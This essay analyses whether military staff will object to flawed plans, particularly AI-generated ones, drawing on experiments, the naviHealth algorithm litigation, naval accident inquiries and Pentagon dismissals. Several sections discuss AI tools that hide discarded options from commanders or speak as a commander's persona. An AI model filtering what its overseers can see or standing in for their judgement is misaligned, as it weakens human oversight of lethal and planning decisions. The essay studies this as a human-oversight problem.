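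Shereshevsky (2026), one of the investigators, describes what is evidently the same study more fully in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

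A gap of this kind shows that people trusted the machine less than other people. It does not by itself show that they were wrong to, so "aversion" may be a slightly unfair word. The result is still some evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends.

Neither experiment seems to have included a superior's preference. At West Point, the researchers presented the adviser as a member of the participant's team, and nobody senior wanted a particular answer. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which appears to outline the Israeli project, describes a comparison of AI with human analysts but does not mention a commander. In both studies the participants made the decision themselves. In the inequality (an officer objects if pV + S > qL), p was therefore close to 1 and q close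 to zero. The experiments measured how many people doubt an AI's output, but not how many of them would tell a superior.

The experiments do bear on how to read an empty dissent form. If military staff were very prone to believe AI, most empty forms would come from officers with no doubts. The experiments suggest that many officers will have doubts, so an officer who leaves the form empty is more likely to be withholding one. These results may not apply to planning tools, however, because the experiments tested judgments about aircraft shapes and air strikes, while a planning tool produces pages of fluent argument that nobody can check in ten seconds. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers may therefore come to believe planning tools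 more as the tools improve.

The Israeli result is also in some tension with press reports about Lavender, an Israeli AI system that generated possible targets in Gaza. Some described operators approving targets after a very brief look. Kahn and colleagues think that early claims of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. If so, operators may have doubted individual targets but approved them anyway because commanders had already decided how much doubt was acceptable. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments on teams could test the effect of orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

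### The major's sums when a machine wrote the plan

An AI-written plan has one real attraction for an objector, which is that nobody in the room wrote it. Detert and Edmondson found that people expect whoever created something to take offence at suggested changes. Software has no feelings to hurt and no evaluations to write. Suppose that this halves q in the worked case, from 0.20 to 0.10. Objecting is then worth 6 against an expected penalty of 4, so the major speaks. (The numbers are still invented, and no study has measured how far an AI author reduces q.)

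This advantage may end once a superior endorses the output. After the commander has told division headquarters that the brigade will cross by the northern bridge, saying that the tool got this wrong also implies that the commander was wrong to believe it. Some commanders might take this worse than criticism of a plan they had written themselves. They also become less likely to change their minds after endorsing the output. If p falls from 0.10 to 0.04, objecting is worth only 0.04 × 50 + 1 = 3 against an unchanged penalty of 4, and the major is silent again. If the endorsement also pushes q back up to 0.20, the penalty rises to 8.

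With the lower q, the major needs p to be above 0.06. An objection worth making at 14:00, when the output has just appeared, may not be worth making twenty minutes later. A headquarters that asks for comments only after the commander has reacted to the AI's ranking will therefore miss the period when an objection is most likely to be worth making.

AI could also raise p. When a dozen staff have spent all night on a plan, accepting an objection means throwing their work away. If a tool can draft a new plan with the correct load limit in a minute, the commander gives up much less by agreeing with the major. This should help most in headquarters where the main obstacle is the work of replanning, and much less where the commander has already made promises to division.

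The quality of the tool also affects V. If the tool is usually right, a vague dislike of its plan is probably worth less than the same dislike of a tired captain's plan. An objection based on something the tool never received, such as the engineer report, keeps most of its value however good the tool is. Crews have made mistakes both by rejecting a system's output and by trusting it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. According to Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026), Patriot missile crews in 2003 trusted automated threat classifications over conflicting human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

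### Who has to justify what

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. The same can happen in planning if the major has to write a paragraph to depart from the AI's ranking but nothing to accept it. Objecting then means certain extra work on top of any risk of a penalty, and somebody can later find fault with the paragraph.

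Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If the major gets the plan changed and the southern route goes badly, the major caused that outcome, but if the major says nothing and the northern bridge gives way, the failure will seem to come from the tool and the commander. This difference raises q for the objector and lowers S for everyone who kept quiet. The research concerns blame in general, so it is only indirect evidence about people who override an AI, but it suggests that requiring reasons only from objectors would strengthen staff's existing tendency to keep quiet.

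One way to even this out is to ask those who accept the output for their reasons. Talbert proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria, but warns that such steps can become a ritual under pressure. For a plan, the logistics section might write a sentence on why the crossing will carry the fuel. To withhold an objection, the major would then have to write something untrue, which most people find harder than leaving a box empty.

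A record of who reviewed the AI's output can also raise S. Suppose the planning system logs that the major opened the crossing plan at 14:05 and accepted it. If the bridge later fails, investigators will ask the major what the engineer report said. If this raises S from 1 to 3, objecting is worth 0.04 × 50 + 3 = 5 against 4, which is narrowly enough for the major to speak even though the commander has endorsed the plan. If endorsement has put q back at 0.20, the comparison is 5 against 8, and the record doesn't change the major's decision.

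Such a record exposes officers who missed the problem along with those who hid it. Some may therefore avoid opening the plan, and others may object to everything to protect themselves. A commander who gets forty defensive objections will probably skim them, which lowers p for the objection about the bridge.

### Less time to object

When AI speeds up planning, an officer may have little time to find out whether a doubt is sound. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people can deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. Both sources are mainly about military operations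 and targeting, where minutes matter more than they do in most planning.

In the worked case, losing time lowers V. Without time to phone the engineers, the major might be only 30 per cent sure that the bridge is too weak instead of 60, which cuts V from 50 to 20. After the commander's endorsement, objecting is then worth 0.04 × 20 + 1 = 1.8 against a penalty of 4. Even with the review record, it is worth only 3.8, which is still less than the penalty, so the major stays silent.

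Late objections may also be less reliable. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because people are short of time and information. The argument is about lethal engagements, but it gives a headquarters another reason to ask for objections early.

If an AI tool drafts three courses of action in a minute, a staff could spend the hours it saves checking them for problems such as weak bridges, but headquarters feel strong pressure to use that time to go faster. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025), who was executive officer of the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, describes telling the staff during an exercise that a 70 per cent solution in three hours was better than a 90 per cent one in six to twelve. This preference is reasonable, because an enemy tank formation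 can move a long way in six hours. But a staff working to that standard has to expect errors in the plan, and an officer who points one out may seem not to have understood that speed comes first.

Eads also had the sections work at the same time in a shared digital workspace instead of waiting for one another's briefings, and credits this with cutting planning time nearly in half. This could also make objecting easier, because a logistics officer who can enter the correct load limit before any course of action exists doesn't have to contradict anybody.

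### Penalties for departing from an algorithm

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, has reportedly treated departure from its algorithm as a fault. naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

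Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, in a series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One of the patients they wrote about was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. The company's algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when, according to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help.

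Some naviHealth employees told the reporters that the technology was taking over their medical judgement. According to the series' Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, the company pressured employees to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays or be fired. It also set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days predicted, which is about four hours on a stay of 16.6 days. Because the target applied to stays overall, an employee could presumably let one patient stay longer, but would then have to make up the difference on other patients' stays.

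The company repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. In a statement, it said that it did not use the tool to decide coverage and that it based those decisions on Medicare criteria and the patient's insurance plan.

The reports of pressure on staff are still allegations, which UnitedHealth was disputing in court at the end of September 2026. The estates of two patients sued the company in November 2023. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that it used AI in place of medical professionals to deny care wrongfully. In February 2025 a federal judge let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records, including any showing whether it designed the algorithm to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The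 et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

If the reports are right, a headquarters should be wary of relying on a rule that its AI is only advisory. naviHealth's tool may officially have been only a guide, but employees who expected to lose their jobs for departing from it still faced a high q. A brigade could accidentally create a milder version of this problem if, for example, it reported how often its sections amend the AI's output and treated a low figure as a sign of efficiency. A logistics officer would infer that amending the output could hurt their next evaluation. The comparison has limits, since naviHealth had money at stake, and the reported penalties were for departing from a prediction,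 not for speaking up about it.

In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The 90 per cent is not an error rate for the algorithm, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but those who did appeal apparently had a very high chance of success. Unlike employees, the patients in the lawsuit did not have careers at risk, but they faced an appeals process with up to five stages, often while seriously ill. A dissent form that takes an hour to complete might similarly go unused, even where staff feel safe.

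### An AI persona of the commander

Some tools carry a superior's authority from the start. In February 2025 Eads used ChatGPT to build a persona of the regiment's commander, Colonel Donald Neal. Eads named it D6.1 after the colonel's callsign, Dragoon 6 (D6). Building it took about eight hours, during which ChatGPT interviewed Eads about how the colonel leads. Eads also gave it the colonel's written guidance, standards for staff work and personality test results, then refined it on real planning tasks.

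During the exercise, D6.1 produced a problem statement, a mission statement, planning guidance and, in less than 30 seconds, the criteria for comparing courses of action. Eads wanted the staff never to have to wait for the commander's input, and considers the experiment a success. The article is an enthusiast's account and includes no test of how often D6.1 matched what the colonel would have decided, or of whether anyone on the staff disagreed with D6.1.

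A persona like this removes much of the advantage of criticising a machine. If D6.1 lists speed as the most important criterion, an officer who questions that criterion seems to be questioning Colonel Neal, who may not have thought about it yet. In the worked case, the major might take the persona's guidance as a sign that the commander has already decided, estimate p at 0.04 and stay silent at 3 against 4. If the commander is in fact undecided and the true p is 0.10, objecting is worth 6, and the staff would be deferring to a preference the commander does not have.

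The persona could also give the major a polite way to object. "I think D6.1 has misread the colonel on this" is much easier to say than "I think the colonel is wrong", and it invites the colonel to answer in person. That only works if the staff can still reach the colonel, and D6.1 is attractive because they don't have to. Eads warns about relying on the tool without checking its output, and recommends disciplined review. The commander has to do some of that review for it to catch a misreading.

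### Options the tool never displays

The discussion so far assumes that the officer can see what they might object to. Talbert describes a different failure, in which an AI system filters the options before a commander sees any of them. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people underrate alternatives they can still see.

Talbert saw something similar while playing the enemy in a training exercise. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance feeds for members of the other team. One of them, in a simple disguise, left by a side exit with their head down, and the system moved that feed down its list, below more confident matches. Data from another sensor later suggested that the person had left. An analyst then rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. The analyst could do this only because the footage was still available and evidence from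 outside the system had raised a doubt. This is one anecdote in an opinion piece, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Suppose the planning tool generates forty courses of action and displays the three it ranks highest. All three use the northern bridge, which looks fastest because the tool has the wrong load limit for it. A plan to cross at a ford further west ranks ninth. An operations officer who would have preferred the ford never sees that plan, and so has nothing to write in the dissent box, however safe it is to disagree.

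The major can still object to the bridge, but now has no alternative to offer. Detert and Edmondson found that many people think they shouldn't raise a problem without a solution, so hiding the ford also makes it harder to raise a problem with the bridge. Human staffs drop options too, but when a captain sketches the ford and a colleague talks the captain out of it, both remember it the next day, whereas nobody remembers the ford if software drops it.

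Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Nobody could read forty courses of action, so a planning tool has to leave most of them out. It could still let staff see the discarded ones, with the reason each was rejected. The major could also ask for a second run using the load limit from the engineer report. If the ford then ranks first, the major has both the evidence and the alternative, and has had to criticise only a number that somebody typed in.

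## Judging the speaking-up climate of a military headquarters

The major has to guess how likely a penalty is (q) and how much it would hurt (L). Someone setting up or inspecting a dissent procedure can learn much of this from personnel rules and recent events. Before trusting the procedure, it helps to know who writes each officer's evaluation, how much one poor report harms a career, how long the commander will stay, what happened to the last person who objected, and what more senior leaders have lately rewarded or punished.

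### Whether the idea suits armed forces

In *Exploring the Utility of Psychological Safety in the Armed Forces*, Swain, Conkey and colleagues (2024), four researchers at West Point, think that some soldiers mostly misread the term "psychological safety" when they assume it means making the army soft. They point out that studies have found benefits from psychological safety in civilian groups that resemble military ones, including surgical teams, which have steep hierarchies, and police officers and firefighters, who work in danger. US Army doctrine also uses the idea. Under a 2022 field manual on developing leaders, leaders should check whether their people "feel psychologically safe and protected".

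Swain and colleagues also point out that researchers have already studied psychological safety in armed forces, and cite four examples. Hedlund and Österberg (2013) studied team training and learning during a Swedish military staff exercise, the setting closest to a planning headquarters. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) examined psychological safety in its major projects, Lobato and colleagues (2023) related it to work stress in the Spanish Air Force, and Wermser and colleagues (2016) considered it in the integration of military units. These studies are of limited use for judging dissent, because a staff can learn a lot in an exercise, and an air force can reduce stress, without anybody telling a commander that the preferred option will fail.

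The comparison with hospitals is also imperfect, because a nurse who falls out with a surgeon can look for work at another hospital, while a major can't take their rank to another army. Hierarchy itself seems to make psychological safety harder to build. Swain and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Appelbaum and colleagues in which trainee doctors who perceived a larger power gap felt less safe.

Psychological safety may also do some harm. In a 2019 study by Deng and colleagues, which Swain and colleagues cite, it sometimes reduced people's motivation to work. Eldor and colleagues (2023) found that performance on routine tasks got worse at higher levels of safety. A planning staff does plenty of routine work, so this is a reason to keep standards high while encouraging objections, though not much of a reason to discourage them.

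A more specifically military worry is unity of command, the principle that one person decides and bears the risk. Swain and colleagues warn that a very psychologically safe climate could give people the false impression that decisions are open to debate, which might weaken discipline. They present this as a possibility for researchers to test and cite no unit in which it happened. The worry seems much stronger after a decision than before it. It is a problem for the brigade if the major is still arguing about the bridge when the first tankers start their engines, but a procedure can address this by stating when the argument ends.

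### From an evaluation to a promotion

In *Ensuring Effective Military Voice*, Rapp (2016) writes that a major who constantly questions a colonel's ideas is unlikely to get good evaluations and so unlikely to advance. Rapp was then a major general and commandant of the US Army War College. The claim is an experienced officer's observation, without data behind it, and Rapp exempts the best units. But the US Army's evaluation system suggests how constant questioning could hurt a major's career even under a fair-minded colonel.

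Under the report forms that the US Army introduced in 2014, two people normally evaluate a staff officer, usually once a year. The rater, who is the officer's immediate boss, describes how the officer performed. The senior rater judges the officer's potential against that of others of the same rank and ticks one of four boxes, from "most qualified" to "not qualified". For a major on a brigade staff, the rater is typically the executive officer and the senior rater is typically the brigade commander. To stop everyone from getting top marks, the Army lets a senior rater use the top box for fewer than half of the officers they rate at each rank.

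The report then goes into the major's permanent file. When the major becomes eligible for promotion, a board of senior officers reads the files of everyone eligible and ranks them. Most board members have never met the major and have many files to read, so the senior rater's box strongly influences the ranking. The list then goes to civilian leaders and the Senate for approval. Long-standing targets are to promote about 70 per cent of majors to lieutenant colonel and about half of lieutenant colonels to colonel. A major whom the board passes over twice usually has to leave or retire.

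Suppose the brigade commander has rated nine majors, so at most four can be in the top box, and the logistics major is currently fourth. If the objection about the bridge slightly lowers the commander's opinion of the major, the major drops to fifth and into the second box. In Burris's experiments, superiors rated challengers below supporters, which suggests that a shift of this size is quite likely. The limit on top marks can turn that small shift into a large L.

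The same shift would harm a major much less if the commander ranked them first or eighth. Officers near the cutoff have the most to lose, and they probably don't know exactly where it is.

One second-box report rarely stops a major from being promoted. According to the Army's own figures, fewer than half of majors can be in the top box in any one year, but 70 per cent are promoted, so at least two in seven of those promoted must have had a lower box that year. A major who would be content to retire as a lieutenant colonel can therefore probably risk one such report. A major who hopes to command a battalion or become a colonel faces tougher competition and has more to fear from it. A report that recommends against promotion is much worse for either of them.

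People at the same briefing differ a good deal in how much they have at stake in speaking up. An inspector can list the section heads with each one's rater, senior rater, and the dates of their next report and promotion board. A major whose board meets in the spring has more at stake than one who was promoted last month. A liaison officer from an allied army, whose superiors at home write the evaluation, may have very little at stake, so an inspector might do well to ask that person what the others aren't saying.

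The commander has superiors to please as well, and this affects p, the chance that an objection changes the plan. In *Loyalty and Dissent*, Barno and Bensahel (2019) explain that the head of each service largely decides who fills three- and four-star posts, with advice from the other four-star officers but no formal board. A few people's opinions therefore matter a great deal at that level. Barno, a retired lieutenant general, and Bensahel argue that this makes ambitious generals cautious. A brigade commander is some way below that level, but one who hopes to become a general has a similar reason not to tell division headquarters that the plan it heard about that morning was wrong.

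The advice one general heard most often in the first years at that rank was "stay in your lane." In a brigade staff that takes this advice seriously, the logistics major can comment on fuel tankers but may hesitate to question the intelligence section's view of the enemy. This is a problem when a single AI tool has produced the whole plan, because an error may fall between the sections' responsibilities, so nobody feels entitled to mention it.

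### How long the commander stays

US Army brigade commanders usually hold the post for about two years, which limits how long the major would have to work for one who resented an objection. But the commander's evaluation stays in the major's file. If the commander writes two, they may be a large part of what the promotion board reads about the major's recent work.

A change of commander makes any earlier assessment of the climate unreliable. Staff may keep quiet out of habit after a harsh commander has left, and staff used to a tolerant commander may speak up and suffer for it under a less tolerant successor. An inspector who arrives in the new commander's first month has almost nothing to observe in the headquarters, and would do better to ask people from the commander's last unit whether those who disagreed with the commander later did well.

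### Asking about the last objection

An inspector can learn a lot by asking several members of the staff when somebody last told the commander that a favoured plan was wrong, whether the plan changed, and whether that person still comes to the small meetings. If four people independently name the same captain, and that captain fared badly afterwards, most of what the staff know about q probably comes from that one case.

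It's better to interview staff members separately than as a group. *The Spiral of Silence, Employee Silence, and Courageous Followership*, a study of the military, discusses people's reluctance to raise a subject when they believe that others disagree. A related problem, pluralistic ignorance, arises when members of a group privately object to something but each assumes that the rest accept it. From the Green Notebook's *Pluralistic Ignorance* (2024) describes a military staff that spent more than twenty hours preparing a briefing for their boss and held up other work for weeks. When the boss cancelled the briefing, the staff assumed that something urgent had come up. They later learned that he had wanted to stay at home and watch a football game, but nobody complained. A group interview with that staff might well have found no problem.

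If nobody can remember an objection, the staff may be afraid to object, or the commander may have had a run of good plans. Asking about a plan that went badly can help distinguish the two, because somebody usually knew about the problem beforehand.

Paper records are a weaker guide. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two researchers at the US Army War College, concluded from discussions with officers that false reporting was common in the US Army. Officers certified that their units had met requirements they had not, often without thinking of this as lying. One cause was that meeting every requirement was impossible. Wong and Gerras cite an earlier Army study in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Discussions can't establish how often officers made false reports, but some were hard to avoid when the required training exceeded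 the time available.

A compulsory dissent form could easily join that list of requirements. If each section has to complete one for every plan an AI tool generates, and the tool generates six in a morning, officers will write "no concerns" the way they certify training. An inspector who finds a complete set of forms should check when they were filled in, because twelve sections reporting no concerns within the same two minutes suggests that they barely reviewed the plan.

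### A grounding in Tokyo Bay

Accident inquiries are useful because investigators can compare what people knew with what they said. The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Grounding of USS Antietam* (2017) traces almost minute by minute how the cruiser ran aground in Tokyo Bay on 31 January 2017.

The ship left port late because of a fault with the throttle controls, and the captain appeared frustrated. During the morning he told the bridge to turn down an internal communications speaker because it was too loud. In a strong wind, the ship anchored 247 yards from its planned anchorage, near shallow water. The captain then took the executive officer and the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, outside to discuss the team's performance.

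The senior quartermaster, a navigation specialist, recommended letting out more chain or moving the ship, and the captain decided to move. At 09:50 the crew logged the shallows at 180 yards, then at 130, 100 and 80 during the next minute. The executive officer and the officer of the deck each recommended a way to manoeuvre clear, but the captain thought there was a greater risk of damaging the sonar dome by speeding up with the anchor still under the ship. Others on the bridge could tell that the ship was still getting closer, but nobody gave the usual naval warning that it was "standing into danger", and it ran aground at 09:53.

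The admiral who reviewed the investigation concluded that the captain's demeanour had discouraged the crew from passing on critical information. The Navy removed the captain from command on 1 March. The investigators also blamed the watch for not giving the captain "forceful backup", which in the Navy means speaking up firmly enough for a superior to notice.

The case is useful for anyone assessing a headquarters because the crew did speak. At least three people made recommendations, so an inspector who asked whether this captain's subordinates offered suggestions would truthfully have been told yes. But nobody gave a blunt warning. This fits the finding by Liang and colleagues that psychological safety matters more for warnings than for suggestions. Another possible explanation is that the captain already knew how close the shallows were and the crew saw no point in telling him again. They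 also had very little time. The admiral's view is plausible, but the investigation can't rule out this other explanation.

### Silence without fear

A speaking-up climate can also fail under a popular commander. In February 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* struck a Japanese training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, from below while demonstrating an emergency ascent to civilian guests. The ship sank within ten minutes and nine people died. *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) records testimony that the crew admired their captain, Commander Scott Waddle, were used to his praise and felt more secure when he was in the control room. Most of them knew his motto, "Safety, Efficiency, Backup".

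*Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel*, a summary by the US accident investigation agency (NTSB), lists inadequate communication between the captain, Scott Waddle, and senior members of his team as part of the probable cause, along with his decision to surface. Captain Robert Brandhuber, a visiting officer who was also aboard, outranked Waddle and had little obvious reason to fear him. Admiral Fargo said Brandhuber should have challenged Waddle's hurried periscope check, according to DVIDS, a US military news service.

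A staff that trusts its commander may stop checking the commander's decisions, and praise doesn't prevent this. An inspector who asked the *Greeneville*'s crew whether they were afraid of their captain would presumably have been reassured, but asking when somebody had last corrected him would have been more useful.

A problem that everyone knows about can also persist because speaking up is futile. Two collisions involving US Navy ships in the Pacific killed 17 sailors in 2017. Barno and Bensahel say that the whole chain of command knew crews were overworked and undertrained, and that fleet leaders complained for years to the Navy's most senior admirals, who did not act. These leaders had already spoken up, so a safer climate alone might have done little except produce more complaints. An inspector can check for this problem by tracing what happened to a handful of old concerns.

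Refused requests are a convenient place to start when judging whether people in a headquarters can speak up, because somebody usually kept a copy. In August 2026 Senator Baldwin's office published a letter relaying a CBS News report about Port Shuaiba, where US soldiers died in an attack on 1 March. According to that report, a sustainment command had asked for extra medical supplies for the site before the attack and was refused. The letter asks the Army to release its own investigation, so this remains an allegation.

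Inquiries also use "backup" for failures that have little to do with courage, and an inspector who treated these as problems of fear would fix the wrong thing. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea after its crew mistook it for an enemy missile. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup among the causes. However, The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working, and the people on watch didn't know because nobody had properly reported the fault. Calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard".

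### Dismissals at the top of the US armed forces

Staff officers also watch what happens to people far above them. Since Pete Hegseth became US defense secretary in early 2025, he and President Trump have removed many senior officers. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* counts at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian leaders who lost or left their jobs. Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of more than two dozen top officers dismissed by early September 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable, because CBS also includes civilians and people who resigned.

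CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026) reports a much larger number, from Hegseth's statement on 30 September that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals, through firings or by cutting posts. A month later Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, described the one-in-five cut as something Hegseth had promised to achieve by the start of 2027. Myers (2026), in *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*, found on 1 December that neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say whether they were meeting the target. Whether the cut is complete or still a target, the one-in-five figure is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to give unwelcome advice, because abolishing a vacant post punishes nobody.

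In October 2026 Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who, as head of strategy, plans and policy on the Joint Staff, was the most senior military planner in the Pentagon. His predecessor, Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, had been pushed out just over a year earlier, reportedly after months of clashes with Hegseth. Cook reports that the reason for Sylvia's removal is unclear, although an anonymous source told ABC News that it was a lack of confidence.

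The department has often given vague reasons, or none, for firing senior officers. Hegseth called General Charles Brown, the first chairman of the Joint Chiefs he worked with, an honourable man but "not the right man for the moment". The Pentagon said it had lost confidence in Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield's ability to lead. When General Randy George left as Army chief of staff in April 2026, about five weeks into the war with Iran, officials gave no reason, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that they had given none for many of the earlier firings.

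Several former officers think the removals of senior officers discourage candor. A retired general argues in The Bulwark's *Donald Trump, Gen. Kruse, and the Perils of Yes Men* that every other officer will learn from the removals to fall in line or risk their career. The general infers that Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency for not echoing Trump's claim about the damage US strikes had done in Iran, and marks the inference with "presumably." McGrath (2026), who spent more than two decades as a Marine Corps officer, similarly argues in *The Pentagon Purge Is Making America Weaker* that the firings replace candid advice with compliance. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders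 without fear of retaliation.

The department's defenders reject this account. When Hegseth first ordered cuts to senior posts, the administration presented them as a way to improve efficiency (Fortune, 2025). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told NPR (2026) that promotions go to those who have earned them and that the process is "apolitical and unbiased". He told Axios that the idea of a department in disarray was "completely baseless". Civilian leaders are entitled to choose their senior military advisers, and a new secretary may reasonably want people who share his priorities, but this doesn't determine what the remaining officers will conclude.

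### Whether officers have gone quiet

The removals are well documented, but their effect on candour is much less so. The former officers describe the message they expect others to take from the removals. A count of dismissed generals cannot show whether a major in a brigade headquarters has taken that message and now keeps quiet about bridges.

The best public evidence about candour suggests that the most senior officers, at least, do voice disagreement. In August 2026 Hegseth's department was extending deployments in the Middle East because of the war. The orders went into a classified book in which military leaders also record their assessments of the risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the heads of the European, Pacific and Southern commands and the Navy's top admiral all responded with a "non-concur", meaning they disagreed with the order but would carry it out. NOTUS's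 *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran* adds that the chiefs of the Army and Air Force agreed to the extension but warned of significant risk.

Eighteen months after the first dismissals, four of the country's most senior officers used a formal written dissent procedure, the non-concur, against an order from the person who had fired so many of their colleagues. Their objections were fairly specific. The Navy's top admiral told Hegseth that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy, according to the Post's reporting in Axios. Parnell called non-concurs "standard", and the evidence supports the department on this point. The procedure also partly answers the worry about unity of command, since nobody who used it was refusing the order.

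This offers only limited reassurance to people of lower rank. Three of the four objectors run commands that would lose forces to the Middle East, and the fourth has to supply the ships. Everyone expects people in those roles to protest, so a protest probably says little about their loyalty. The major's role offers no such protection. One set of orders is also not enough to tell whether the objections were milder or fewer than they would have been in 2024. Comparing several years of non-concurs would help, but the books are classified.

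The leak may discourage future objections. Parnell called the Post's publication of the assessments "a crime" and "a betrayal of the force". He was angry about the disclosure, not the dissent, but Rapp had noted a decade earlier that officers hold back advice when they fear it will become public. An admiral who softens the next non-concur might therefore be more worried about it being published than about how Hegseth will react.

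Events in Washington could affect a brigade more directly through promotion lists. Axios cites a New York Times report that Hegseth personally removed at least 45 officers from such lists in 2026. The normal process had already selected these officers, so a good file no longer guaranteed promotion. In March Senator Jack Reed said that removing four of them would be illegal if reports about the case were accurate, while Parnell called the reporting "fake news". NBC News later reported that Hegseth had blocked further promotions, including those of more than a dozen Black, Hispanic or female officers.

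Staff officers who believe that race, sex or ties to a previous administration decided those cases may well fear for their careers without thinking that silence about a bridge would protect them. But if they believe the officers were dismissed for speaking candidly, q rises for every objection they might make. When the department gives no reason, each officer has to guess, and two majors on the same staff can draw different lessons from the same dismissal.

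An inspector in a US headquarters can use this by asking staff officers, in private, why they think Sylvia lost his job. An officer who answers that Sylvia must have told somebody the truth about a plan has probably already decided to keep his own objections out of the dissent box. Few officers will have inside knowledge, so the answers won't reveal much about Sylvia himself.

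## Measuring whether staff will object

A questionnaire can reach a whole staff in an afternoon, while private interviews can take an inspector several days. Swain and colleagues recommend adding questions on psychological safety to the command climate surveys that many military leaders already run. But officers who are afraid to contradict their commander at a briefing may be just as afraid to do it on a form.

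### Seven statements about a team

The usual measure of psychological safety is the seven-item scale from Edmondson's study of office-furniture teams. People rate each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Four of the statements are favourable: members can bring up tough issues, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine the respondent, and the team values the respondent's skills. The three unfavourable statements describe a team that often holds mistakes against people, sometimes rejects people for being different, and makes it hard to ask for help. The analyst subtracts each answer to these three from 8 before averaging all seven, so that a higher score means more safety.

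Edmondson mixed favourable and unfavourable statements to limit the distortion from people who give every statement the same answer. If a tired captain ticks 7 for all seven statements, reverse-scoring the unfavourable ones leaves four 7s and three 1s, which average 4.4, near the middle of the scale. If all seven statements were favourable, the captain would get the highest possible score, 7.

Some users of the scale have given up this protection. Koike, Imamura and colleagues (2026) phrased every statement favourably when they surveyed 685 employees of a Japanese university hospital for *Associations of psychological safety and perceptions of organizational environment among healthcare workers*. Swain and colleagues, writing for military leaders, also print an all-favourable version. One of its statements says that people on the team "sometimes accept others for being different", which members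 of a fairly intolerant unit could truthfully agree with. A commander who uses the scale should use Edmondson's original wording.

Even the original wording produces inconsistent answers. *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses* dropped the statement about undermining because answers to it conflicted with answers to the others. The statement begins with "No one", and people tend to misread it as unfavourable. Dropping it raised the scale's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related statements, from 0.65 to 0.76. The usual minimum is 0.7. Alpha was 0.82 for Edmondson's teams but only 0.57 in *Predictors of patient safety competency among emergency nurses in Iran*. A multinational headquarters, where many officers answer in a second language, should check the alpha for its own staff before relying on their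 average score.

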